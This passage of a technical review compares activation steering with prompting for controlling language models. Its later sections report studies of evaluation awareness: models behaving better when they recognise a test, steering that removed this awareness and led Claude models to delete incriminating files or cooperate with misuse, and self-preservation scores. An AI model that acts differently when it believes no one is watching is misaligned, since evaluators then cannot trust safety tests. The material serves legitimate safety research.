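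Prompting also worked better than steering for getting models to use analogies. In *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), steering improved the analogies that instruction-tuned models wrote, but explicitly asking for an analogy remained the strongest method across seven models. Steering a model towards analogy in general does not guarantee that the analogy will fit the topic. The results for occupational roles were similar. In *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* (2026), steering raised the share of Qwen's answers that clearly expressed a role from 9.3% to 32.0%, but never did better than giving the model the role in a prompt.

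### Sentiment, topic and toxicity in summaries

*Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2026) found a larger advantage for steering. It tested thirteen Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, on summarising chats, news articles and scientific papers. The researchers steered the models with difference-of-means vectors for sentiment, topic, toxicity and readability. For prompting, they added a short phrase to the request, such as an instruction to emphasise positive outcomes. The table shows results for the 1-billion-parameter Llama on news articles.

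| Measure | Plain request | With instruction | Steering, strength 1 | Steering, strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (−1 to 1) | −0.08 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| Focus on the main topic (0 to 1) | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Toxicity (0 to 1) | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Reading level (US school grade) | 12.6 | 10.4 | 10.2 | 11.1 |

At strength 1, steering does about as well as the instruction. At strength 2, it does better for sentiment and topic, but the text is often worse. In one check judged by another model, fluency fell from 0.98 without steering to 0.93 at strength 1 and 0.45 at strength 2, while faithfulness to the source fell from 0.93 to 0.92 and then 0.69. Positive steering sometimes made the model add good news that was not in the article. Prompting had a negligible effect on quality. Heyman and Vandeputte compared the methods at equal quality for personality, but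 this study did not, so some of steering's advantage comes from accepting worse summaries.

Quality loss differed between attributes. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, summaries stayed about equally close to human-written ones at sentiment strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, but toxicity steering clearly reduced quality at strengths above 1. At high strengths, the toxicity vector mostly made the model repeat offensive words. Braun and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which counteracted both the vector and an instruction to use toxic language.

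Neither method was better overall at controlling readability. Telling the model to use simple language worked about as well as steering, and telling it to use complex language raised the reading level to 15.2, compared with 14.3 for steering at strength −2. Stronger steering towards simplicity raised the reading level slightly, perhaps because the text was starting to degrade.

### Why the two work well together

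Braun and colleagues got the best balance of control and quality by combining an instruction with moderate steering. In Gemma 12B, steering alone took a strength of about 1.5 to move the average sentiment to around 0.5, but with a matching instruction, a strength of 0.5 was enough. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama, moderate steering greatly increased toxicity only when combined with an instruction to produce toxic text.

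Bigelow and colleagues' rule that the effects of prompting and steering add in log-odds could explain this. A prompt and a steering vector that each barely change the probability can together change it a lot, without the strong steering that ruins the text.

In the study of occupational roles, adding weak steering to a role prompt also raised the success rate, by 5.0 to 7.8 percentage points in all five settings where the researchers could keep the text coherent enough. But the combination can make text less coherent. On Qwen, in the setting where steering alone reached a 32.0% success rate, average coherence fell from 95.3 to 91.7. Braun and colleagues likewise found that prompting can amplify the damage from strong steering.

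### Small models and larger ones

Early results made steering look better partly because the models were bad at following prompts. In 2023, the researchers who developed contrastive activation addition tested it on sycophancy in Meta's Llama 2. Alex Turner reported in a post that they put sycophantic or non-sycophantic examples in the prompt and measured how likely the model was to choose the answer that agreed with the user. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the sycophantic examples had almost no effect, while the steering vector had a strong one. Where examples did have an effect, steering added roughly the same amount on top.

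In this test, the model already gave the agreeable answer an average probability of 80%, which left limited room for the examples to raise it. The vector still raised it, so the limited room cannot fully explain the examples' result. On a separate set of open-ended questions, adding the vector increased sycophantic answers from 8% to 22%, and subtracting it reduced them to 1%. Turner expected steering to work as well on frontier models, but later commented "I was wrong!" next to that prediction.

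Larger models usually follow instructions better. On AxBench, prompting scored 0.731 with the 2-billion-parameter model and 1.075 with the 9-billion-parameter model. Braun and colleagues found that both methods worked better in larger models, but prompting improved more and caught up with steering, which was ahead in small models. Their largest model had 70 billion parameters, well below frontier scale. Most of the other comparisons here used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, where prompting is probably weakest.

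For current large models, prompting is the better default for anything that needs exact words, numbers or a close fit to the topic. Steering is most useful for attributes that run through the whole text, such as personality, wordiness or tone, especially when the model only partly follows an instruction. Sentiment falls in between, because a single vector controls it fairly well, but prompting still did better in the tests by Xu and colleagues, which also rated quality.

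### Higher scores and internal states

A higher score for steering does not show that it reaches internal states that prompts cannot. The best replacement models closely copied the activations that an instruction produces, yet they scored at least as high as prompting on the personality test. Their advantage can come from applying the same change more consistently.

A low score for prompting is also weak evidence that prompting cannot produce a behavior, because that claim covers every possible prompt and these experiments tested only particular ones. AxBench used one instruction per concept, and Braun and colleagues added one short phrase to their requests. If such a prompt fails to make a model toxic, another might still succeed.

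Steering and prompting can match on one measure but differ on another. In *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?*, Fan (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer questionnaires as 100 different people. In one condition, the model first wrote about a time when it had felt grateful, a standard way of inducing gratitude in psychology experiments. In another, Fan instead steered it with a gratitude vector made from texts by human participants.

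At a strength of about 2.7, the vector raised reported gratitude as much as the writing task did. But on a related measure, elevation (feeling uplifted by others' goodness), the vector already exceeded the writing task's effect at 2.5 and came closest to it at 1.8. None of the strengths tested matched the writing task on both measures. Part of the mismatch arose because leaving out the writing raised elevation even without a vector. Fan found a cleaner difference in a second experiment, about feeling in control. Steering towards control reduced the model's reported desire for predictability, which the writing task had not reliably changed.

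Prompting and steering can also differ in how they affect what a model says about itself and what it does. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) used the same text as a system prompt and as the source of a steering vector, then measured both the models' descriptions of their attitude to risk and their choices. In 21 of 28 comparisons, prompting had a larger share of its effect on the choices than steering did. In four cases, all on Qwen, steering moved the choices in the opposite direction to the intended one, which prompting never did.

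## Whether any prompt can produce a steered internal state

Experiments can test only some prompts, so a claim about every possible prompt needs a proof. Mishra and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, almost surely (with probability one) no prompt exactly produces a steered internal state. The implications for behaviour depend on how the proof works and what it assumes about numbers.

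### Prompts as points in a continuous space

A model with a limited prompt length accepts only a finite number of prompts, and the activations they produce are separate points in a continuous space. Mishra and colleagues call the empty regions "holes".

Counting alone doesn't show that steering produces an activation no prompt can produce. Researchers usually build steering vectors from the model's own activations, and adding and subtracting these might exactly equal the activation from another prompt. To rule this out, Mishra and colleagues adapted a proof from *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) that two different prompts almost surely never give the same last-token activation. This property, called injectivity, is separate from surjectivity, which would mean that every activation comes from some prompt.

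For two prompts s and s′, let h(s; θ) be the last-token activation in a model with weights θ. The prompts collide when

gap(θ) = ‖h(s; θ) − h(s′; θ)‖²

is zero. A transformer computes h by adding, multiplying, dividing by positive numbers and applying smooth functions such as the exponential. This makes the gap real-analytic, meaning that near every point it equals its Taylor series. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. Such a set has no volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area, and weights picked at random have no chance of falling in it.

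So one choice of weights that gives the two prompts different internal states is enough to prove that collisions have probability zero. If the prompts end in different tokens, Nikolaou and colleagues switch off every layer so that only the embedding remains, and give the two tokens different embeddings. If the prompts end in the same token but differ earlier, they set one attention head to carry information from the first differing token to the last position.

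Weights that start at random almost surely stay out of the collision set during training, because a step of gradient descent can stretch or bend a region of possible weights but can't flatten a region that has volume into one that has none. Someone could still create a collision on purpose, for instance by giving two tokens the same embedding.

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in real models. They compared the last-token activations of 100,000 texts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 in the last.

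### Random vectors, difference of means and deliberate matches

For a random steering vector v, the proof needs only one change. The gap becomes

gap(θ, v) = ‖h(s′; θ) − (h(s; θ) + v)‖².

When v = 0, the new gap equals the old one, which is not zero everywhere, so the new gap is not zero everywhere either. Steering with a random vector therefore almost surely does not produce the activation of s′. It also almost surely does not produce the activation of any other prompt, because the union of finitely many events of probability zero has probability zero.

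A difference-of-means vector is not random, because the same weights produce both the vector and the activations it changes. A toy model shows why it still misses. Suppose that each word's activation is a single number: g for "great", n for "nice", a for "awful" and b for "bad". The steering vector is (g + n)/2 − (a + b)/2. Adding it to "awful" gives exactly the activation of "great" only if

a + n = b + g.

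The equation fails when a is 1 and the other numbers are 0, so it does not hold everywhere, and random numbers satisfy it with probability zero.

If there is only one word on each side, however, the vector is g − a, and adding it to a always gives g. Mishra and colleagues exclude this case by requiring at least two examples with the attribute and two without, so the theorem does not cover Turner and colleagues' "Love" minus "Hate" vector. Adding that vector with a coefficient of 1 to a run on the prompt "Hate" exactly reproduces the activations of "Love" in the layer where it is added, so a prompt can produce some steered states.

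For real transformers, Mishra and colleagues also assume that the example prompts differ in length, and that no position has the same token in all the prompts on one side. Read literally, the token assumption fails for most chat models, which start every prompt with the same marker. But the proof step that explains how the assumption is used seems to need much less. It would fail only if every example with the attribute ended in one particular token and every example without it ended in another.

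An experimenter could also choose a vector to make a steered activation match some prompt's activation. The vector would equal the difference between the two runs' activations at that position. Mishra and colleagues prove that adding the same vector at the next token almost surely breaks the match, because the difference there is almost surely not the same. Using a new vector for every token could maintain the match.

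### Searching for the missing prompt

Injectivity also makes it possible to recover text from activations. SipIt, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues, tries tokens in the first position until one reproduces the activation, keeps that token, and moves on to the next position. It can work one position at a time because each activation depends only on its own token and earlier ones. Using gradients to choose which tokens to try first, it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 small without an error, in an average of 28 seconds each.

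Mishra and colleagues ran SipIt on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. They used two steering vectors, one for an "evil" persona and one that made the models refuse less, with ten prompts for each. The algorithm recovered the prompts from unsteered activations, but with steered activations it failed at the first token for every model and prompt.

Prompts' failure to reproduce a steered activation at the first token is weak evidence that steering does anything unusual. Nothing comes before the first token, so prompts can produce only as many activations there as the vocabulary has tokens, and almost any change to an activation would give one that matches none of them.

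When asked how to get ahead in a career quickly, the Llama model normally recommended clear goals, skills and a network. Steered towards the evil persona, it advised against wasting time on mediocre people and suggested sabotage. The researchers then picked, for each position, the token whose natural activation was closest to the steered one. These tokens formed the original question, word for word, and without steering that question produced the ordinary answer. Most other cases also returned the original prompt, and the rest returned it with only small changes.

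Mishra and colleagues take this as a sign that steering shifts activations in a way that no other prompt can imitate. A simpler explanation is geometric. Suppose the steering vector has length 3, and swapping one token for another moves the activation by 5 at right angles to it. The steered activation is then 3 away from the original token's activation and about 5.8 away from the other token's. For the other token to be closer, the swap would have to move the activation more than about 4.2 of those 5 units along the steering vector. That threshold falls as the steering vector gets longer, yet the nearest text stayed close to the original even at high coefficients. Swapping single tokens therefore seems to move the activations very little in these directions.

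Swapping single tokens is unlikely to produce a persona. A longer prompt that tells the model to answer like a villain is a more obvious candidate, but SipIt cannot find such a prompt because it searches only for prompts of the same length as the original.

To test longer prompts, Mishra and colleagues put between 1 and 64 examples of the steered behaviour before the question, this time for the refusal vector. They then compared natural and steered activations at the tokens of the question and of the steered answer. In Llama, the two were closest with no examples and moved apart as the number of examples grew, even though 32 or 64 examples made the model behave more as it did when steered. In Qwen and Gemma, the distance changed less, but the examples did not bring the activations close either.

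Straight-line distance is a crude measure here because a prompt with 64 examples changes many things besides the attribute. If the examples moved an activation the full 3 units along the steering vector and 6 units perpendicular to it, its distance from the steered activation would double from 3 to 6, even though the attribute matched perfectly. Also measuring the projection onto the steering vector would distinguish the two kinds of change. The distances also lack a baseline such as the one Heyman and Vandeputte used, the distance between two instructions that mean the same thing.

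Other searches for a prompt that produces the steered activations also failed. When the researchers put a steered answer in the prompt and told the Llama model to copy it, the model did so word for word, but its activations still differed from the steered ones. An automatic prompt optimiser didn't find a matching prompt either. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that failed searches like the one with examples do not rule out a matching prompt, so the claim about all prompts rests on the theorems.

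### What an exact miss implies about behaviour

The theorem about random vectors applies even to a vector of length one billionth, which would leave the model's text unchanged. In that case, the original prompt produces the same behaviour without steering, even though no prompt produces the exact steered state.

Mishra and colleagues sometimes claim more than this. One of their captions concludes that "steered model behavior is not exhibited by any real prompt." Their own copying test is a counterexample, though a trivial one, because the prompt had to contain the answer. They also dispute Bigelow and colleagues' account, in which prompting and steering both shift the odds of a given behaviour. The theorems do not contradict that account, because it does not require prompting and steering to produce identical states.

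A prompt whose activations are close enough to the steered ones will produce the same text, because the model's output probabilities change continuously with its activations. Suppose a model always writes the token with the highest logit, and under steering the logit for "sabotage" is 2 higher than any other. A prompt will also produce "sabotage" if every logit differs from its steered value by less than 1. If this holds at every token, the two answers will be identical even if the activations never match exactly.

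The paper's practical warning is still sound. A successful steering experiment does not show whether someone who can only write prompts could get the same result, so safety tests should measure steering and prompting separately, as Mishra and colleagues recommend.

The distance that steering moves a model from its natural states varies a lot. Shih and colleagues tested function vectors that were dozens of times longer than the change that worked examples make. They call these edits unnatural, but they mean only this ratio, measured at one position in one layer.

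To test whether the model soon turns such an edit into a lasting record of the task, they also added the vector in its usual layer and subtracted it in a later one. Subtracting it soon after it was added removed the effect, so the model had not yet stored the task in another form. In another test, they changed which output labels were correct. The unsteered models followed the new labels, but part of the steering effect stayed with the old ones. A prompt that explained the task would presumably not have this problem.

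The direction of a steering change matters as well as its size. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) used questions such as which day is four days after Monday to compare steering in a straight line, the usual method, with steering along a curved surface fitted to natural activations. Steering along the surface gave outputs much more like the model's natural ones. If the days form a circle of radius one, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is only 0.22 from the centre, where no day lies.

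But steering does not always go that far. Heyman and Vandeputte trained vectors to imitate an instruction, and the vectors came about as close to the instruction's effect as a reworded version of it did.

### When numbers have sixteen bits

The theorems treat activations and weights as real numbers, but computers store them with a fixed number of bits. The weights that a computer can store form a finite set, which has measure zero, so a result that holds "almost surely" is not guaranteed to hold for any particular stored model. The theorems still give a reason to expect exact matches to be rare.

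Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, notes that low-precision training and gradient clipping also fall outside the guarantee. In tests on Llama and Qwen models, von Strauss found no collisions at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but found a few with activations rounded to 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions with 4-bit weights. The two results are compatible because rounding the weights produces a slightly different model whose activations can still take many values, while rounding the activations can make two nearby ones identical.

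Finite precision also changes the counting argument. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many tokens a vector could hold. A vector of 2,048 numbers at 16 bits each, the size used in the smallest Llama 3 model, has 32,768 bits. A token from a vocabulary of 128,256 carries at most log₂(128,256) ≈ 17 bits, so the vector could hold about 1,931 tokens.

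We can use the same numbers to compare how many prompts and how many activations are possible.

| Prompt length in tokens | Bits in the prompt | Possible prompts compared with possible activations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 170 | at most one activation in 2^32,598 has a prompt |
| 1,000 | 16,969 | at most one in 2^15,799 has a prompt |
| 1,931 | 32,767 | about as many prompts as activations |
| 2,000 | 33,937 | 2^1,169 prompts per activation on average |

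Beyond about 1,931 tokens, there are more prompts than possible activations, so some prompts must share an activation at their last token, and the map from prompts to activations is not injective. The searches for collisions were very unlikely to find such prompts, because even 5 billion pairs are a tiny fraction of the possible pairs.

For these long prompts, counting no longer settles whether every possible activation at a single position has a prompt that produces it. Many of the possible bit patterns represent enormous numbers that a model would never compute, and the activations that prompts produce may occupy only a small part of the space. A steered activation could lie outside that part, especially if the steering vector is dozens of times longer than a natural change.

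Matching a whole steered run is much harder than matching one activation, because each additional position adds 32,768 bits to match, while each additional prompt token supplies only 17. If the question and the steered answer together have 60 tokens, their activations in one layer contain about 2 million bits, and a prompt prefix would need about 116,000 tokens to contain as many.

Another problem is that later layers can attend to the long prefix's tokens, which don't exist in the steered run. Even if the prefix produced the right activations at all 60 positions, later layers could still compute something different if they attended to the prefix.

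Mishra and colleagues concede that their theorems don't cover rounding. When they repeated the experiments on a Llama model compressed to 4 bits, they again found steered activations far from any natural ones. They leave to later work the questions of when rounding could make steered and natural activations match, and how close steered activations come to natural ones.

### Vectors that match no text

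Researchers had already found a gap between text and vectors at the model's input. A continuous prompt is a series of vectors placed before the input in place of token embeddings. Researchers train these vectors by gradient descent until the model does a task well, keeping the model's weights fixed. The vectors need not match the embeddings of any real tokens, but one can try to read them by finding the closest token to each.

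Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues showed in *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) how misleading such a reading can be. They trained continuous prompts for GPT-2 on five tasks, including classifying film reviews by sentiment, with a penalty that kept the vectors near a chosen text. The 62 texts they used included instructions for unrelated tasks and random sentences. For four of the five tasks, the closest tokens overlapped with the chosen text by at least 94% on average, while accuracy fell by 2% or less. One prompt that read as a line of C++ code sorted film reviews into five classes with 50.5% accuracy, about the same as prompts trained without the penalty.

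This is possible because infinitely many vectors have the same closest token, and a deep network can respond very differently to two such vectors. The penalty reduced accuracy by only 0.2% in the largest GPT-2 model, which has more room for such differences, compared with 1.2% in the smallest.

The steered career question is a similar case. The text nearest to its activations was the original question, but the model gave a different answer. In both cases the nearest text is a poor guide to what the model will do, so even if that text produces ordinary behaviour, other text might not. For example, ordinary instructions can get a model to classify film reviews, even though the text nearest to a given continuous prompt may not. These results also complicate the argument from continuity. A prompt that comes close enough to a steered state must produce the same behaviour, but it may have to come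 much closer than the distance between neighbouring tokens.

A free vector can also carry much more information than a single token. Kuratov and colleagues trained one input vector per text to make a model reproduce that text. The smallest Llama 3 model could reproduce up to 512 tokens from one vector, and Llama-3.1-8B up to 1,568. On average, the vector reduced the smallest model's uncertainty about passages from books by 2,120 bits, about 6% of the 32,768 bits it could hold in theory.

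A text prompt needs at least 125 tokens to supply 2,120 bits. Someone limited to shorter prompts therefore has fewer outputs to choose from than someone who can set one vector freely. Without that limit, they can put the text in the prompt and ask the model to repeat it. Researchers usually choose a steering vector to strengthen one attribute, which takes far less information than specifying a page of a book.

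### Which outputs prompts can force

Whether a prompt can produce a given behaviour is a question about outputs, and control theory has tools for it. Engineers use control theory to work out which states of a machine an operator can reach. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) treats the prompt as the operator's input and examines which outputs some prompt of at most k tokens can force when a fixed text follows it.

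They proved a limit for a single attention layer. Its output at each token of the fixed text mixes information from that text with information from the prompt. Let e be the length of the part that the fixed text alone contributes at right angles to the desired output. The prompt has to cancel whatever remains of this part, and it cannot do so if

e > kγ,

where γ depends on the layer's weights, the fixed text and the maximum length of the prompt's vectors. If e = 3 and γ = 0.5, no prompt of fewer than six tokens can produce the desired output. The limit loosens in proportion to the length of the prompt. It also applies to continuous prompts of the same length, because the proof restricts only how long the prompt's vectors are. But it covers one layer, and an output that it does not exclude may still be out of reach.

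Bhargava and colleagues used automatic search to test what prompts can do in whole models. They took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia and looked for prompts of at most ten tokens that would make a chosen token the model's most likely continuation. On Falcon and Llama models with 7 to 40 billion parameters, they found a prompt for the passage's true next token more than 97% of the time. For the 75 tokens to which the model assigned the highest probability, they succeeded at least 85% of the time.

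They also drew targets evenly from the whole vocabulary, including tokens to which the model assigned extremely low probability. For Falcon-7b, they found prompts that produced 46% of these targets. Among the successes, the prompt length required had little to do with the token's original probability, and four tokens or fewer sometimes made one of the least likely continuations the most likely. An output's low probability under ordinary prompts is therefore poor evidence that no prompt can produce it. A better search or a longer prompt might reach some of the remaining 54%. All these targets were single tokens, which are much easier to force than a persona that lasts for a whole answer.

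*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso et al., 2026) studies attributes of longer text, such as formality. Prompts form a countable set, so the outputs they can produce do too. Most exact formality scores between 0 and 1 are therefore unreachable, for the same reason that most exact activations are. *GenCtrl* avoids this problem by allowing a margin of error, so a request for 0.33 succeeds if the score falls within that margin.

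They divide the scale into N intervals and sample prompts at random. To be sure, with confidence 1 − δ, of hitting every interval that these prompts reach with probability at least p, it is enough to draw

log(δ/N) / log(1 − p)

samples, provided this is at least N. With ten intervals, 95% confidence and p = 0.05, that means 104 samples. The formula requires no knowledge of how the model works, so it applies equally to steering, although the experiments tested only prompting.

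Researchers asked three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters to write a story with a given formality score. After each attempt they told the model the story's score, for up to five rounds. Without examples, none of the models covered the whole scale reliably. With five examples in the prompt, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B did, but SmolLM3-3B still did not. Larger Qwen models covered more of the scale, but with one attempt and no examples, even the 14-billion-parameter version missed the requested score by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random scores.

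These guarantees hold only for the kind of prompt the researchers sampled. An interval that stays empty is probably out of reach for requests in that form, but another wording might reach it. Cheng and colleagues had checked by hand that some inputs produced stories at both ends of the formality scale. The models' failure to cover the scale therefore reflects how poorly they followed numerical requests, and does not show that any level of formality is impossible to prompt.

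## Attributes that steering changes when instructions do not

Researchers cannot try every prompt, but they can look for an attribute that a steering vector changes and a serious search for prompts fails to change. There is some reason to expect one, because a model can dispute a prompt, comment on it or treat it as evidence about who wrote it, whereas a steering vector changes the activations without adding text. For example, if an examiner writes "this is not a test", the model might infer from that sentence that it is being tested. Subtracting a vector for being in a test adds no such sentence.

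Steering outperforms prompting if the best steering vector has a higher success rate than the best prompt at the same level of coherence. One good vector is enough to show that steering can achieve a high success rate, but a limited search for prompts can underestimate the best prompt and make the gap look too large. A limited search could explain the sycophancy test on the smallest Llama 2 model, where examples in the prompt had almost no effect.

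A high S can also be misleading. The vector may disrupt the model so much that almost any vector of the same length would have changed the behaviour. Or it may change what the model says about the attribute but not the attribute itself. These problems arise with the two attributes that text seems least likely to change, which are the model's belief that it is being tested and its account of what it meant to say.

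### Weakening the belief that it is in a test

Language models can often tell a test from ordinary use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports that linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B could separate test prompts from real ones and correctly classified current safety tests. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test will look safer than it is, so evaluators try to weaken that recognition and see whether the behaviour changes.

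Counting how often a model mentions a test is not enough to measure evaluation awareness. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites UK AI Security Institute results on two versions of Claude. Opus 4.6 identified tests more often than Opus 4.5 when testers asked afterwards (45.5% vs. 12.5%), but mentioned them less often without being asked (2.3% vs. 11.0%).

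Hua and colleagues studied steering in a model they had trained to behave differently during evaluations. According to Donnelly and colleagues, the training taught the model to write type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, in evaluations but not in deployment (ordinary use). The model also learned to treat any contact with a certain fictional company as an evaluation. Steering it towards deployment reduced the type hints.

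Anthropic has steered this belief in several of its models before releasing them. Its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's safety tests, describes 100 invented scenarios that gave the model a chance to misbehave, for instance by deleting evidence. Without steering, Claude said in over 80% of them that it seemed to be in a test, and it never misbehaved. The researchers then subtracted one of 14 vectors at every token. Ten were sparse autoencoder features for ideas such as fake content or living in a simulation. The other four each came from contrasting two prompts, such as a description of a test with a simulated user and a description of a conversation with a user.

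All 14 vectors made Claude mention tests less. Some also made it misbehave, in at most 8–9% of scenarios, while most had an effect of 1–5% or none. Ten random features of the same length as the chosen ones caused no misbehaviour. If the researchers ran each on all 100 scenarios, there was no misbehaviour in 1,000 runs, so the largest effects are unlikely to be due to chance. But the researchers had tuned the steering strength to make the effects as visible as possible, and the random features matched the length of the chosen features but not of the four prompt differences.

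The effect also depended on the scenario. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, steering raised misbehaviour from none to one or a few cases, but in another set, about financial crimes, there was still none. Without steering, the older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the first set and over 40% of the sabotage scenarios.

Anthropic ran similar experiments on later models and published them in the system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) and Claude Mythos Preview (2026). The experiments relied mostly on automated audits, in which another model generates scenarios and plays the other roles.

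| Model | Control vectors | Effect of steering on misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | Random features | From 0% to at most 8–9% in one set of scenarios |
| Opus 4.5 | Random features | Modest rise in audits, with a weaker rise from the controls |
| Opus 4.6 | Differences between neutral sentences | Moderate rise in audits with one of four vectors |
| Mythos Preview | Differences between neutral sentences | Moderate rise in audits with all three vectors |

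In the two most recent experiments, the rise was mainly in cooperation with misuse or harmful instructions. Deception and attempts to gain power changed little.

### Disruption, speech or belief

In Opus 4.5, random features had a weaker version of the same effect, so Anthropic concluded that some of the rise came from pushing the model outside its normal range. The neutral sentence pairs used later, such as one saying that a train arrived at a station or left it, are a better control because they produce vectors in the same way as the real pairs. In Opus 4.6, vectors from these neutral pairs had a much smaller effect than the one successful evaluation vector. The other three evaluation vectors also had little effect, but they reduced mentions of tests less than the successful one did, so they may have been poor at weakening the model's belief that it was being tested.

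Steering in both directions is another way to check whether behavior changed because of the belief or because of general disruption. If weakening the belief makes a model behave worse, strengthening it should make the model behave better, or at least not worse in the same way. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tried this on Qwen3-30B-Thinking, whose self-preservation score was 33.2% without steering. The score fell to 22.4% when the model was steered in one direction and to 27.0% in the opposite direction. General disruption explains that pattern better than a change of belief, though the model's scores varied so much that it could also be chance.

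It is harder to tell whether steering changes the model's belief that it is being tested or only how often it mentions that belief. Anthropic tested this in Opus 4.6 with an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations. They applied it to 50 random tokens from each reply in the blackmail scenario. Steering almost eliminated explicit mentions of a test, but the oracle's answers still showed signs of awareness in a fairly large share of replies. By this measure, steering reduced mentions of the belief more than it reduced the belief itself.

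The measure is crude, because a reply counted as aware if any of the 50 readings suggested a test. Oracles also did poorly in the study by Donnelly and colleagues, where the best readout predicted whether a model would signal awareness with a median AUC of only 0.632. Still, judging steering only by the fall in mentions would have greatly exaggerated its effect.

One Sonnet 4.5 transcript suggests that steering can change behavior even when the model hasn't mentioned being tested. Without steering, Claude refused to delete incriminating files and didn't mention a test. When Anthropic subtracted the vector for testing, Claude did its routine work and then deleted the files. Anthropic took this as a hint that unspoken awareness of being tested had contributed to the refusal. But the steered model also skipped its usual reasoning about the deletion, and Anthropic acknowledged that steering might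 just have made it reason less well.

None of these experiments tested a prompt telling Claude that it was in real use. That comparison would have been easy, since several of the vectors are differences between activations on two written descriptions of the situation. The results therefore show that steering can change Claude's conduct, but not that an instruction would have failed to change it.

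### When researchers tried the sentence as well

Donnelly and colleagues did make the comparison, on a model they had trained to signal when it believes it is being evaluated. They wrote 164,470 synthetic documents about X100, a fictional family of models that put the symbol § in their answers whenever they believe they are in an evaluation. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on these documents and then trained it not to discuss evaluations or the symbol in its reasoning. The presence or absence of the symbol therefore labels each answer, even when the model doesn't mention a test.

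The researchers used three prompts. One told the model only that it was an X100, and the other two added either that it was deployed or that this was not an evaluation. For steering, they computed a vector on the original Qwen from contrasting descriptions of evaluation and deployment, then added it at six layers. The table shows how often the symbol appeared.

| Source of the questions | No statement | Told "deployed" | Steered to "deployed" | Told "not an evaluation" |
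|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 99.9% | 97.9% | 79.1% | 0.5% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 99.7% | 98.3% | 90.6% | 0.1% |
| Reasoning puzzles (BBH) | 63.2% | 61.0% | 37.9% | 0.9% |
| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | 5.0% | 3.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Real conversations (WildChat) | 14.8% | 7.6% | 0.9% | 0.2% |

On TruthfulQA, the first prompt lowered the rate by 2 percentage points, the vector lowered it by about 21, and a slightly different prompt lowered it by 99. With only the first prompt, this would have looked like a clear case of steering changing an attribute that prompting cannot. Donnelly and colleagues suggest that "deployed" was weak because a model can be deployed and under evaluation at the same time. Prompting also raised the rate more than steering did. On HarmBench, telling the model that it was in an evaluation raised the rate to 94.3%, while steering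 raised it to 40.8%.

The comparison is not quite even. The researchers limited the steering strength to protect the model's performance, so a stronger vector might have had a larger effect but lowered performance. The successful prompt may also have changed the symbol without changing the belief. The model had learned a rule about evaluations, and it could have applied that rule to the sentence in the prompt without accepting the sentence as true. An independent measure of the belief would help, but the steering direction did not work as one. It predicted the symbol no better than chance on three of four sets of questions, even though adding it had a large effect.

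Prompt edits can also give a model less reason to suspect a test, without adding a reassurance that it could doubt. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* (2026) found that evaluation awareness depended on how plausible the task was, and that it disappeared even in capable models once instructions for the model to reflect on its own thinking were removed from the system prompt. *StealthEval* (2025) used a linear probe to score how much prompts looked like tests, and had a language model rewrite them to look more like ordinary use.

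*The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025) reports that the reasoning model QwQ, without steering, complied with 69.7% of prompts that presented a task as hypothetical and 36.2% of those that presented it as real. The hypothetical framing presumably raised compliance because nothing seemed to be at stake. Steering QwQ and other models away from test awareness had mixed effects. Some models complied more with harmful requests, as Anthropic's results would suggest. The belief that a situation is a test can therefore make a model more or less careful, so a vector for it has no single expected effect on conduct.

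### Accepting a word the model did not write

A model's account of its own intentions seems even harder to change with text, because the model could check any claim about what it meant against what it was about to say. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) tested whether Claude does this. Lindsey showed Claude a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but replaced the reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked in the next turn whether it had meant to say that word, Claude usually said it was an accident.

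Lindsey then repeated the conversation but added a vector for "bread" to the activations before the forced reply, a procedure called concept injection. Claude often said it had intended the word and made up a reason for it. In the bread example, the reason was so strange that Claude partly took it back, but in another example it confidently defended the word. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 changed their answers this way more than other Claude models, though many of those also showed some effect.

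General disruption is an unlikely explanation. Lindsey compared the matching vector with vectors for random other concepts, and checked that Claude could still copy out the original sentence, to make sure the vector had not overwritten it. Injecting the right concept after the forced word, while Claude read the question about it, did not have a similar effect. This timing control is especially useful because a vector that only made Claude inclined to agree, or to talk about bread, should have worked in the later position too. The model seems to compare the word with something it computed earlier, which the injection alters.

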